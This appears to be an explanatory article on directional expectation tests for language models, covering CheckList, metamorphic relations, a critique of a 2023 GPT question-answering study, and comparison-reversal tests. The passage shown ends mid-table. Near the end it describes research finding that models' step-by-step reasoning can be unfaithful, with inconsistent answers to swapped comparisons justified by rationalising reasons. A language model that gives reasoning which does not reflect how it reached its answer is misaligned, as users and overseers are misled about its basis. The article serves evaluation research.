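# Directional expectation tests: do language models change their answers as the tester intends?

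## What a directional expectation test is

In a directional expectation test (DIR), the tester states which way a language-processing program's output should move if the input changes in a certain way, makes that change, and checks whether the output moved as expected. The method grew out of software engineering. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) named it in *Beyond Accuracy* and included it in CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing language systems by their behaviour alone. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large bodies of text and reply in free text to a written instruction (a prompt). For these models, the test helps show whether changing a prompt to get a different answer changes the answer in the way the user meant.

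One of the original tests concerns sentiment analysis, the task of scoring how positive or negative a text is. Ribeiro and colleagues added a short insult, such as "You are lame.", to the end of tweets addressed to airlines. An insult cannot make a message friendlier, so the score must not become more positive. A system fails on a tweet only if the insult raises the score by more than 0.1. A companion test adds praise ("You are extraordinary.") and fails a system if the score falls by more than 0.1.

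They ran these tests on three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, further trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates in per cent for the two directional tests and, for comparison, two tests of other types.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
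| DIR: add a positive phrase | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| INV: switch place names | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| MFT: short neutral sentences | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

Google's service rated more than a third of the tweets as clearly more positive after an insult was added. All five systems are now outdated. The commercial figures date from November 2019, and BERT and RoBERTa, as used here, classified text rather than writing answers. The results illustrate the kind of fault the method can find, but they are not evidence of how current models behave.

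The rule also passes some tweets automatically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of a tweet that starts above 0.9 cannot rise by more than 0.1, whatever the system does with the insult. The failure rate therefore depends partly on the scores before the edit.

### Three types of test

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test (MFT) checks one ability using simple cases with known answers. Ribeiro and colleagues tested negation by filling a template with stock words to produce many sentences like "I didn't love the food." Google's service failed on 76.4% of them.

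An invariance test (INV) changes an input in a way that should not matter for the task and checks that the output stays the same. If a customer hopes that an airline will be the first to fly to Cuba, replacing Cuba with Canada should not change the sentiment. A directional expectation test (DIR) also edits an existing input, but the tester expects the output to change in a particular way, or at least not to change in the opposite way.

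Invariance tests (INV) and directional expectation tests (DIR) should be used together because each can catch faults the other misses. A broken sentiment program that returns "neutral" for every text passes every invariance test. It also passes the insult test, which requires only that the score not rise. Only a test that requires the score to change would expose the fault. A program that gives a different answer after any edit fails every invariance test, but it passes every directional test in which a change of answer is enough.

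Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a pair of tests on a second task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. In the invariance test, they changed the same name in both questions, which should not have changed the verdict. BERT failed in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. In the other test, they changed the name in only one question, so the two could no longer be duplicates, and the failure rates were 35.1% and 30.1%. Someone who had run only the invariance test would have thought the models were fairly sound and missed these higher failure rates.

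MFTs detect errors that the other two kinds of test can miss, because a model can respond properly to an edit even when its original answer was wrong. BERT never failed the insult test, yet it mislabeled 94.6% of plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian," because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

Two trials suggest that CheckList helps practitioners find bugs, but they are weaker evidence for directional tests in particular. In a two-hour experiment with 18 practitioners, those who used parts of CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it, but the researchers had asked everyone to write only MFTs. Microsoft's sentiment team spent about five hours with the full method and wrote roughly 30 tests, half of them MFTs and the rest split between INV and DIR. The team found many bugs it had not known about in a product it already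 tested heavily.

### Why the tester needs no labelled answers

INV and DIR both apply metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the outputs for two related inputs must be related, and a tester can check it without knowing the correct output for either input. Software engineers introduced metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to determine, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a search engine. Nobody knows how many results a search for "software" should return, but it should return more than a search for "software testing". If it returns fewer, something is wrong.

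Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use the standard formal version. Let *f* be the system under test, *x*₁ the original input and *x*₂ the edited one. A metamorphic relation is then an implication from an input relation Rᵢ to an output relation Rₒ:

Rᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ Rₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If Rᵢ holds between the inputs, Rₒ must hold between the outputs. The tester reports a fault when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. In the airline test, Rᵢ is "*x*₂ is *x*₁ with an insult added" and Rₒ is "the second score exceeds the first by no more than 0.1". In an invariance test, Rₒ is "the two outputs are the same". Neither relation involves the right answer, so the airline tweets needed no labels and a tester can generate thousands of such pairs. An MFT differs because it compares each output with a known answer.

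In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A model can satisfy the relation by being wrong twice in a matching way. Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happens because they used labelled datasets. In about 27% of their test pairs, the relation held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong. In another 11% or so, the relation failed although the original answer was right, so checking that answer against its label would have found no error.

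### Three kinds of expectation

"The output should change as expected" can mean several things, and they differ in how much a pass is worth.

The insult test uses a monotone expectation, which allows the score to stay the same or move in one direction, but not to move in the other direction by more than a set tolerance. *CheckList*, the code that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) released with their method, implements this expectation as a function with settings for the label to watch, the permitted direction and the tolerance (0.1).

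Another kind of expectation specifies the answer the model must give after the input is changed. For example, if the questions are "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?", and we replace "England" with "Turkey" in the second, the model must answer "not duplicates". This is stricter than a monotone expectation, but it checks only the answer after the change. A model that wrongly called the original questions different, and gives the same answer again, also passes.

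The loosest expectation is only that the output should change. The CheckList code also includes an example of this, a function that compares the old prediction with the new one and passes the model if they differ. When there are only two possible labels, a changed prediction must be the other label, but an open answer can change to anything. If a tester changes "the capital of France" to "the capital of Germany" and the answer goes from Paris to Madrid, the model passes. A model can also pass because its answers vary randomly.

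Whichever kind of expectation the tester picks, they have to pick it before seeing the outputs, because someone who looks first can describe almost any change as the expected one. The expectation also has to be right, which can be difficult. Racharak and colleagues define a negation test in which the edited question must receive the opposite answer. In their example, "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so a model that understands the double negative keeps its answer and fails the test as defined.

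Sometimes the right expectation depends on how finely the tester measures the output. Zheng and colleagues give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as a pair that should receive the same sentiment label. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" may properly raise a sentiment score. So the same edit calls for an invariance test if the output is a label and a directional test if it is a number. Similarly, *JevOut* (2026) says that the right expectation for added context depends on whether the new material changes which answer is correct.

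### What is harder when the output is free text

A tester can tell whether a sentiment score went up by comparing two numbers, but a language model's replies are text, and two replies can give the same answer in different words. A tester who compares "Paris" with "The capital is Paris" letter by letter will report a change even though the answer is the same.

The usual remedy is to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compute how similar the lists are. Cho and colleagues did this with a small language model, counting two replies as equivalent at a similarity of 0.8 or higher, as different at 0.4 or lower, and as neither in between. They chose these thresholds by inspecting preliminary results by hand. A more serious limitation for directional tests is that a similarity score doesn't show whether the second reply is more positive, more cautious or more accurate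 than the first. For that, the tester needs a measure of the property that was supposed to change.

A model's reply to the same prompt can also change by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Zheng and colleagues note that some variation can remain even with settings meant to remove it. In *LLMORPH*, a paper on the software behind their study, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe giving GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, a sentence about where glaciers form and a question that, in their judgement, the sentence does not answer. The model correctly replied "unknown". When they added some stray spaces to the input, it replied "cirque", a word from the sentence. With only one reply to each version, nobody can tell whether the spaces caused the change or the model would sometimes have said "cirque" without them.

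Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a way to tell whether an edit changed a model's replies or the replies only varied by chance. The tester collects many replies and builds two distributions of similarity, one showing the variation expected if the edit had no effect and the other showing the variation found with the edit. A significance test then gives the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, and an estimate of its size. The procedure works for any edit and needs no access to the model's internals. It can show that an edit made a difference, but the tester still has to check whether the difference went the intended way.

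### A large trial on language models

The 2025 study by Cho and colleagues shows the combined effect of these difficulties. They screened 1,024 papers, kept 44, and collected from them 191 metamorphic relations covering 24 language tasks. Most of the relations require equivalent outputs, and the next most common kind requires only that the outputs differ. Relations that specify "more positive" or "stronger" come from sentiment analysis, where the output is easy to put on a scale.

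They then ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming how two things mentioned in a text are related. The average failure rate over 561,267 tests was 18%, and rates for individual test relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest average rate at 14% and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%. Failure rates varied more between tasks than between models, with 12% for question answering and 32% for naming how two things are related.

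Models failed several of the relations that require a change in output more often than the typical relation, which had a failure rate of 15%. When the researchers removed keywords from the input, the output did not change enough in 39% of cases. The failure rate was 27% both for adding a negation and for substituting antonyms. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping two entities whose relation runs only one way, such as parent and child, after which the model should have named the opposite relation. Cho and colleagues count this among their most effective tests, but they warn that two entities can be related in several ways at once, so a correct answer can look like a failure. Adding emphatic adverbs, which should make a sentiment stronger, led to failure in only 14% of cases.

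The researchers examined 967 of these failures by hand (their introduction gives the number as 937), taking three from each combination of model, task and relation. About 62% were genuine faults and about 38% were false alarms. Because the sample gives rare and common failures equal weight, multiplying 18% by 62% does not give a true fault rate. The share of false alarms ranged from zero to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

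The most common cause of false alarms was the edit itself. A step that should have introduced a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model can't reasonably be expected to recover. Other edits changed the input too little to justify the change in output that the relation required. Hermes 2 carried out the more complicated edits and was also one of the models under test, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible source of bias. The remaining false alarms came largely from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the similarity measure did not treat "unknown" and another way of declining to answer as equivalent. In arithmetic, the rule that *x* and −*x* have the same square has no exceptions, whereas different testers will carry out an instruction like "replace the keywords with unrelated terms" differently. Zheng and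 colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff, in which a relation that is too weak misses real failures and one that is too strong raises false alarms.

The researchers also repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times each. In 62% of them the model failed in at least six of the ten runs, and in 28% it failed every time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems a little too strong, since the other 38% of the reported failures occurred in no more than half of the runs. They also didn't repeat the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed if run again.

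### Terms for tests on questions and answers

In question answering, the answer type is the kind of thing an answer must be, such as a person, a date, a number or yes/no. The answer to "Who wrote *Emma*?" must be a person. A tester can request a particular type by adding an instruction such as "Answer with a year" to the question.

An output complies if it has the requested property, even if the answer is wrong, and it is correct if the answer is right, whatever its form. For example, if a model is asked what year the Berlin Wall fell and replies "1991", it complies but is wrong. If it replies "a year after the Seoul Olympics", it is right, but whether it complies depends on how strictly we interpret the request.

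The most common measure of correctness is exact match (EM), which counts an answer as right when it matches a reference answer. Strict matching marks "in 1989" as wrong if the reference is "1989", so researchers often loosen the rule. A 2023 study that applied directional tests to OpenAI's GPT models did this. How much researchers loosen the rule affects the result of any test that relies on EM.

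A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt is an instruction or set of examples that makes the model write intermediate steps before its answer. The best-known is the sentence "Let's think step by step." A reasoning model is trained to produce a long reasoning trace before answering, even without such a prompt, so a CoT prompt may add little. Multi-round questioning means asking for related information in one or more turns before asking the question itself.

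Directional tests of these prompts require different information. If the tester expects the answer to be a year, they can check that it is one without knowing which year is right. Testing whether step-by-step reasoning improves the answer requires knowing which answers are correct, so the tester again needs the labelled data that metamorphic relations were meant to make unnecessary. An instruction can also have a side effect, which is a change in some property of the output that the user did not ask to change. For example, asking for only a year might produce a year but make it less likely to be the right one. Controllability is the degree to which a user can obtain an intended change in output by changing the input.

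## The three tests applied to GPT models in 2023

In *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?*, Tan, Min and colleagues (2023) used directional expectation tests (DIR) to measure how controllable OpenAI's GPT models were. The tests were part of a larger study of whether ChatGPT could replace programs built for knowledge-based question answering (KBQA). These programs look up answers in a large store of facts, such as the public database Wikidata. The language models in the study had no access to such a store and answered from what they had learned in training.

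The whole evaluation used about 190,000 questions from eight public datasets, six in English and two multilingual. More than half came from one dataset, KQA Pro. The five OpenAI models were GPT-3, two versions of GPT-3.5 (v2 and v3), the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced all of them, so the results describe early models.

Each question had a label for its answer type: person (PER), location (LOC), organisation (ORG), date (DATE), number (NUM), yes/no (Boolean), reason (WHY) or miscellaneous (MISC). It also had one or more labels for the reasoning it required, such as counting, comparing, filtering by a condition or combining sets. A multi-hop question requires one fact to find the next, as in "Where was the director of *Alien* born?" A star-shaped question combines several facts about the same thing. Where a dataset had no labels, software assigned them.

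GPT-4 beat the best specialised programs on four of the eight full datasets, and ChatGPT beat them on three. On KQA Pro, GPT-4 scored 57%, compared with 94% for the best program. It did much better on locations (74%) than on numbers (45%) or dates (42%).

One DIR test used 80 questions, another probably used about 520, and the third probably used 1,433. The precision of their results depends on these much smaller numbers, not on the 190,000.

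### How the study scored answers

Two of the three DIR tests use a loosened version of exact match (EM). GPT models usually answered in sentences, so Tan and colleagues treated every noun phrase and verb phrase in a reply as a possible answer. They also added other names from Wikidata for the reference answer. If no phrase matched exactly, a small language model computed how similar each phrase was to the reference, and a similarity of at least 0.78 counted as a match.

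They chose 0.78 by checking the models' answers to 3,000 questions by hand and trying thresholds from 0.38 to 1. Exact matching alone scored 3.89% of answers wrongly on average, and the looser rule reduced this to 2.71%. An error rate this low matters little if it is the same with and without a prompt, but a prompt that changes the form of the replies may also change the error rate. A longer reply, for instance, contains more phrases and so has more chances of a match.

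The 2.71% figure also excludes numbers, dates and yes/no answers. The researchers did not use similarity for these, because "1989" and "1988" would score as similar, and they drew the 3,000 questions only from the other types. The study gives no error rate for numbers and yes/no answers, which account for some of its largest effects.

### Editing a reasoning phrase

In one test, which I'll call the query test for short, the model had to write a database query for an edited question.

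The query language was SPARQL, which retrieves facts from knowledge bases such as Wikidata. A SPARQL query specifies which facts to find and what to do with them, such as counting or sorting. For "What is the highest mountain in Peru?", a query could find all mountains in Peru, sort them by height in descending order (`DESC`) and keep the first. If a tester changes "highest" to "lowest", the query should sort in ascending order (`ASC`).

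Tan and colleagues describe the procedure in an earlier version of the paper, in which they ran the DIR tests only on ChatGPT. They showed the model a question with its correct query, changed a reasoning phrase in the question, and asked in the same conversation for the new query. In the final version, they checked by hand whether the new query contained the expected keyword. They left out GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 v2 because these models "did not undergo code learning", although elsewhere in the paper they describe GPT-3.5 v2 as trained on code. The table shows how often the other models passed.

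| Operation | GPT-3.5 v3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set operations | 45% | 75% | 65% |
| Filtering | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Counting | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Comparison | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| All four together | 62.5% | 73.75% | 71.25% |

The earlier version reports 20 questions per operation for ChatGPT. The other models' percentages are also multiples of 5, so they probably had the same number per operation. On that basis, GPT-3.5 v3 passed 50 of 80 questions, ChatGPT 59 and GPT-4 57.

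This test comes closest to the definition of a DIR, because the tester knows before the model replies which keyword should appear. However, it scores the query the model writes, not an answer in words. A query can contain the right keyword and still retrieve the wrong facts, for example because it names the wrong property. A model could also answer the edited question correctly in words without being able to write SPARQL. The earlier version of the paper describes a stricter check, in which the researchers compared the whole query with the expected one. ChatGPT's scores are identical in both versions, so it is unclear which check produced them.

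The researchers also supplied the original query themselves, so the model never answered the original question and there was no change in its output to observe. The test shows whether a model can adapt a worked example, which makes it resemble a minimum functionality test (MFT) with a known answer.

Tan and colleagues conclude from scores of around 73% that even the latest GPT model had "a high degree of randomness" in reasoning operations, but the scores can't establish this. A model that failed the same 21 questions every time would also score about 74%. Distinguishing random errors from consistent ones would require asking the same questions repeatedly.

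### Naming the type of answer

In the answer-type test, Tan and colleagues added a prompt naming the answer's type after each question and compared EM scores with and without the prompt. The table gives the changes they reported, in percentage points.

| Answer type | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 v2 | GPT-3.5 v3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUM | +17.14 | +14.28 | +22.85 | +7.15 | +4.29 |
| Boolean | +15.71 | −8.57 | +17.14 | +4.28 | +7.14 |
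| LOC | +5.71 | +7.14 | +18.57 | −1.72 | +11.43 |
| ORG | +4.29 | +14.28 | −7.14 | −5.35 | +5.71 |
| DATE | +4.29 | +2.86 | +4.71 | −8.58 | 0 |
| PER | 0 | +2.85 | +10.00 | −3.64 | −2.86 |
| WHY | 0 | +12.13 | +9.09 | −3.03 | −6.06 |
| MISC | +1.43 | −4.28 | −12.86 | +6.78 | −4.29 |

Scores on numeric questions rose in all five models, and scores on yes/no questions rose in four. Tan and colleagues single out these two types as the ones the prompt helped fairly reliably. Scores on location questions also rose in four models, by slightly more on average than scores on yes/no questions. Scores on questions with miscellaneous answers fell in three models, which is not very surprising, since the label "miscellaneous" gives a model little information about the answer.

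The stated purpose was to check the models' "ability to control the output answer type", but EM measures whether an answer is correct, not whether it is of the requested type. If a model first names a theatre and the prompt makes it name the wrong composer instead, the answer type has changed as intended, but the EM score stays the same because both answers are wrong. To test control of the answer type, the researchers would have had to count how many answers were people, dates or numbers with and without the prompt.

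The prompt also named the right answer's type. A model that already answers a "when" question with a date has nothing to change when the prompt requests a date, so a tester could expect only that the score would not fall. It fell in 12 of the 40 cells, five of them ChatGPT's. Some falls may have come from wrong labels, since software assigned some of the labels and a wrong one would have steered the model away from the right answer. Others may be due to chance.

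Some of the gains may also reflect easier scoring. In the full evaluation, GPT-3 got only 40% of yes/no questions right, although random guessing would get about half. One likely reason is that many of its replies contained no clear yes or no for the scorer to match. If so, a prompt that asked for yes or no could raise the score by changing only the form of the reply.

### Asking about key nouns first

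In the multi-round test, Tan and colleagues asked the model for information about the key nouns in a question before asking the question. They call this a "naive" form of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, though it asks only for background facts, not reasoning steps. The changes in EM, again in percentage points, were as follows:

| Type of question | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 v2 | GPT-3.5 v3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
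|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUM | +35.66 | +32.95 | +34.12 | +30.62 | +20.00 |
| WHY | +6.06 | 0 | 0 | +6.06 | +2.62 |
| Boolean | +3.36 | −5.04 | −2.10 | +3.36 | 0 |
| ORG | +2.73 | −3.64 | −1.82 | −3.63 | +3.3 |
| LOC | −2.67 | +1.78 | −1.33 | +0.89 | +2.22 |
| MISC | −1.40 | −0.35 | 0 | −1.75 | −3.00 |
| PER | −2.00 | −5.33 | −2.00 | −4.66 | +11.11 |
| DATE | −3.77 | +0.76 | −1.51 | −1.50 | −2.71 |
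| Counting | +35.66 | +38.54 | +38.99 | +35.78 | +11.11 |
| Filtering | +10.43 | +5.46 | +8.18 | +9.47 | +0.93 |
| Set operations | +10.79 | +4.86 | +6.34 | +7.82 | +2.05 |
| Comparison | +1.35 | −2.26 | −1.13 | +0.45 | −1.88 |
| Multi-hop | −1.60 | −1.18 | −1.61 | −1.47 | +2.82 |
| Star-shaped | −1.69 | −0.85 | −1.26 | −1.41 | +2.68 |

The first eight rows group the questions by answer type, and the last six group them by type of reasoning. Numeric questions improved by 20 to 36 points, far more than any other answer type. Multi-hop questions changed by less than three points in every model.

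Tan and colleagues did not state an expected direction beforehand. They aimed to observe "the effectiveness and sensitivity of CoT prompts for different question types", and any pattern of gains and losses would have met that aim. The lack of a prediction matters most for the multi-hop questions. Collecting facts before answering ought to help when one fact leads to the next, so a tester could reasonably have predicted a gain on these questions, and would have been wrong for four of the five models. Without a prediction, the researchers could report the gain on numbers as support for CoT and the multi-hop result as a limit on its usefulness.

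They also write that the procedure helped GPT-4 more than the other models, but the table doesn't support this. GPT-4 had the smallest gains of the five on numbers, counting, filtering and set operations. Its average change across the eight answer types was 4.2 points, against 4.8 for GPT-3. It did improve on more answer types than the others, which is perhaps what they meant.

### How many questions lie behind the percentages

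The paper gives no sample sizes for the answer-type and multi-round tests, but readers can work them out from the percentages. In the answer-type test, nearly all the changes for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are multiples of 1.43 percentage points, which is one question in 70, so most answer types probably had 70 questions each. The WHY changes are multiples of 3.03, which fits 33 questions. Only the +4.71 for dates fits neither number, and it may be a misprint.

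ChatGPT's changes follow a different pattern. They are the same as in the earlier version of the paper, where its MISC score rose from 73.73% to 80.51%, or from 87 to 95 out of 118. The same calculation gives 55 to 58 questions each on people, locations and organisations. ChatGPT apparently answered a partly different set of questions from the other models, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

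For the multi-round test, ChatGPT's scores imply 1,433 questions, of which it answered 777 correctly without the extra round. Both totals match those in the study's invariance test (INV), so Tan and colleagues almost certainly reused those questions and answers. GPT-4's changes do not fit these sample sizes, so it seems to have had a different sample. These are all inferences from rounded percentages and could be checked against the data and code that the researchers released.

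Converting the percentages back into numbers of questions also shows that almost all of ChatGPT's multi-round gain came from counting questions. It gained a net 79 correct answers on questions with numeric answers, including a net 78 on counting questions, and lost a net six on all other questions. The NUM and counting rows in the table therefore reflect the same improvement. The smaller gains on filtering and set operations may well come from the same questions, because a question could have several reasoning labels.

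A plausible explanation, which Tan and colleagues did not test, is that the preliminary round made the model list the things it then had to count. For example, one question in the datasets asks how many keyboard instruments the producer Jim Jonsin uses, and a model that has just described Jonsin may already have named them.

### How large a change must be to count

The invariance test gives an idea of how much scores move when nothing important has changed. Tan and colleagues asked each question in its original form, with spelling errors, and in a paraphrase. They called a model stable on a question if it was right all three times or wrong all three times, even if the wrong answers differed. The stability rates were 77% for GPT-3, 80% and 83% for the two versions of GPT-3.5, 79% for ChatGPT and 92% for GPT-4.

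Adding spelling errors to the 1,433 questions changed whether ChatGPT answered correctly on 219 of them (15%), and paraphrasing changed it on 201 (14%). Many of these changes were in opposite directions and cancelled out, but spelling errors still reduced the number of correct answers by 61, nearly as many as the 73 ChatGPT gained from the multi-round procedure.

GPT-4's results in this test look odd. On all 1,433 questions, it was right on the misspelled version exactly when it was right on the paraphrase. Every other model got one version right and the other wrong on more than 170 questions. Perhaps someone recorded one set of results twice, in which case the stability rate of 92% is too high.

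To judge whether a prompt made a difference, a tester should compare the two answers to each question and count how many changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these counts, because questions that the model got right both times, or wrong both times, give no information about the prompt's effect. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for evaluating language models, recommends the test for right-or-wrong measures such as EM, in its exact form when there are fewer than ten changes.

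The exact form is the same as a sign test. Let *g* be the number of questions gained (wrong without the prompt, right with it), *l* the number lost, and *m* = *g* + *l*. If the prompt has no effect, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. When *g* is larger than *l*, the two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(*m*, *g*) + C(*m*, *g* + 1) + … + C(*m*, *m*)] / 2^*m*

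where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flips out of *m*. Tan and colleagues published only net changes, so the flips in this table are invented. The net changes are ones that occur in their answer-type test.

| Gained | Lost | Net change out of 70 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | +4 (+5.7 points) | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 (+5.7 points) | 0.125 |
| 14 | 2 | +12 (+17.1 points) | 0.004 |
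| 20 | 8 | +12 (+17.1 points) | 0.036 |

A prompt with no effect would produce a split at least as uneven as nine gains and five losses about 42% of the time. Even four gains with no losses would not reach the usual 5% threshold. The net change must be at least six questions to reach it, and six is enough only if there are no losses (p = 0.031).

By this rule, at least 27 of the 40 cells in the answer-type table could not be significant, whichever answers flipped, because each represents a net change of fewer than six questions. GPT-4 has only one cell that could be significant, its gain of eight questions on locations, and ChatGPT has one or two.

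If the prompt had no effect and a researcher tested all 40 cells at the 5% level, about two would look significant by chance. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.00125. A cell would then need a net change of at least 11 questions to be significant. Only five cells changed that much. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 v3 both gained enough on numbers and yes/no questions, and GPT-3.5 v3 also gained enough on locations.

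Such a correction treats each cell separately and ignores agreement between models. Numeric scores rose in all five models, by a net 46 correct answers in about 350 attempts. That increase is hard to attribute to chance, even though the models answered many of the same questions. The combined results are therefore stronger evidence that naming the answer type helped with numbers than any single cell for ChatGPT or GPT-4.

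The multi-round gain on numbers is clearly a real difference in scores. ChatGPT went from 61 to 140 correct answers out of 258. Even in the least favourable case, where it lost all 61 and gained 140 others, p would be below one in a million. The small losses on multi-hop questions are less clear. ChatGPT's score fell by about 10 questions out of 680, well within what rewording alone could cause.

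In the query test, ChatGPT beat GPT-4 by only two questions out of 80, but Tan and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as aligning more closely with expectations. The widest gap in any category was on set operations, where ChatGPT scored 15 out of 20 and GPT-3.5 v3 scored 9. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten.

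Leaderboards that rank current models have the same problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied a paired test to one public leaderboard and found too little data to support 11 of 40 pairwise model rankings. The paper required an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. By that standard, detecting a 5.7-point change when a fifth of the answers flip takes roughly 480 questions, about seven times as many as the answer-type test had for each type.

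### Are stronger models more sensitive to prompts?

Tan and colleagues noticed that naming the answer type helped ChatGPT and GPT-4 less than it helped the older models. They concluded that "more powerful models are more sensitive to the content of prompts" because those models understand language better. If sensitivity means how far the score moves, their table shows the opposite. The average absolute change was 5.1 points for ChatGPT and 5.2 for GPT-4, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3, 8.3 for GPT-3.5 v2 and 12.8 for GPT-3.5 v3.

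Much of the change in the newer models' scores could be noise. If 10 of 70 answers flip at random, the score changes by about 3.5 points on average, and by more for the 33 WHY questions. The average changes for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are not far above that.

A ceiling effect could explain part of the difference between old and new models. A model that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve and more correct answers to lose. In the full evaluation, GPT-4 got 72% of yes/no questions right and GPT-3 got 40%. But a ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT started at 36% on numeric questions in this test and gained only seven points.

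A simpler explanation may be that the newer models could already identify the type of answer required from the question, so the prompt added little. The slides' summary of the test, that answer-type prompts produced better results for weaker models, fits this explanation and describes the data better than the claim about sensitivity does. In practice, users would have to word their prompts more carefully as models improved if stronger models were more sensitive, but could leave out the answer-type prompt if it had become redundant.

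### Repeats, wordings and control prompts

Repeating each question would reduce the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Prediction noise was typically larger, and averaging over several answers removes much of it. In one comparison, averaging over five successive versions of a model in training raised the result from a doubtful 1.7 standard errors to a clear 3.5. Averaging does not reduce data noise, so a test with 70 questions would still need more questions.

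A tester should also try several wordings of the prompt. Tan and colleagues compared one simple form of prompt with none, and they found in their invariance test that rewording a question can change whether ChatGPT gets it right. If one instruction to answer with a number raises the score and three similar instructions do not, the result applies only to that wording, not to naming the answer type in general.

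Neither step shows what in the prompt made the difference. To find out, a tester needs a control prompt, which changes the input in a similar way but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. In the answer-type test, the control could be a sentence of similar length that names no type. In the multi-round test, it could be a preliminary question about something unrelated. If ChatGPT's counting then improved just as much, the facts about the key nouns could not be the reason.

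## Editing the question: does the answer follow the edit?

In the 2023 query test, Tan and colleagues edited questions but scored database queries. Later researchers edited questions and scored the answers instead, which are closer to what a user sees. They have used three kinds of edit, each requiring a different change in the answer.

Reversing a relation must flip the answer. If a model answers yes to "Does Buffalo, New York have larger area than Lota, Chile?", it must answer no when the places are swapped. The test checks a metamorphic relation between the two answers, so the tester doesn't need to know which place is larger.

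When the tester changes a condition or quantity in a question, the correct answer must also change, and the tester must be able to calculate the new one. Suppose two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours. If the slower car drives at 80 km/h instead, they meet after exactly two hours. The model fails if its answer changes to anything other than two hours.

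An edit can also make a question unanswerable, and the model must then respond that it has no answer. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, made the two cars drive in opposite directions and still asked how many hours they would take to meet, when the right answer is that they never meet.

### Reversing a comparison

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked language models whether X exceeds Y and, separately, whether Y exceeds X. They made 4,834 pairs of questions from 29 sets of facts, including the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the locations of towns. They chose obscure items whose values were neither very close together nor very far apart. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before answering yes or no.

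In one pair, the question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) correctly answered no in 198 of 200 replies. The reply printed in the paper gives the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 replies. The printed reply to the swapped question gives the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

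A model can also give the same answer to both questions by chance, particularly when it doesn't know the facts. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, which means that at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same word.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions, such as all those asking whether one book is shorter than another, leaned towards yes or no by at least five points from an even split.
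- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The 15-out-of-20 rule would not be enough by itself to exclude chance. If a model picked yes or no at random, about 4% of pairs, or roughly 200 of the 4,834, would reach 15 matching answers. But random picks would produce about as many double yeses as double noes, so the group as a whole would stay close to an even split. A lean in one direction across a group of up to 100 pairs is much harder to attribute to chance.

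The table gives the share of pairs that met all three conditions for most of the models, with the year of each model's release.

| Model | Year | Pairs counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 6.54% |
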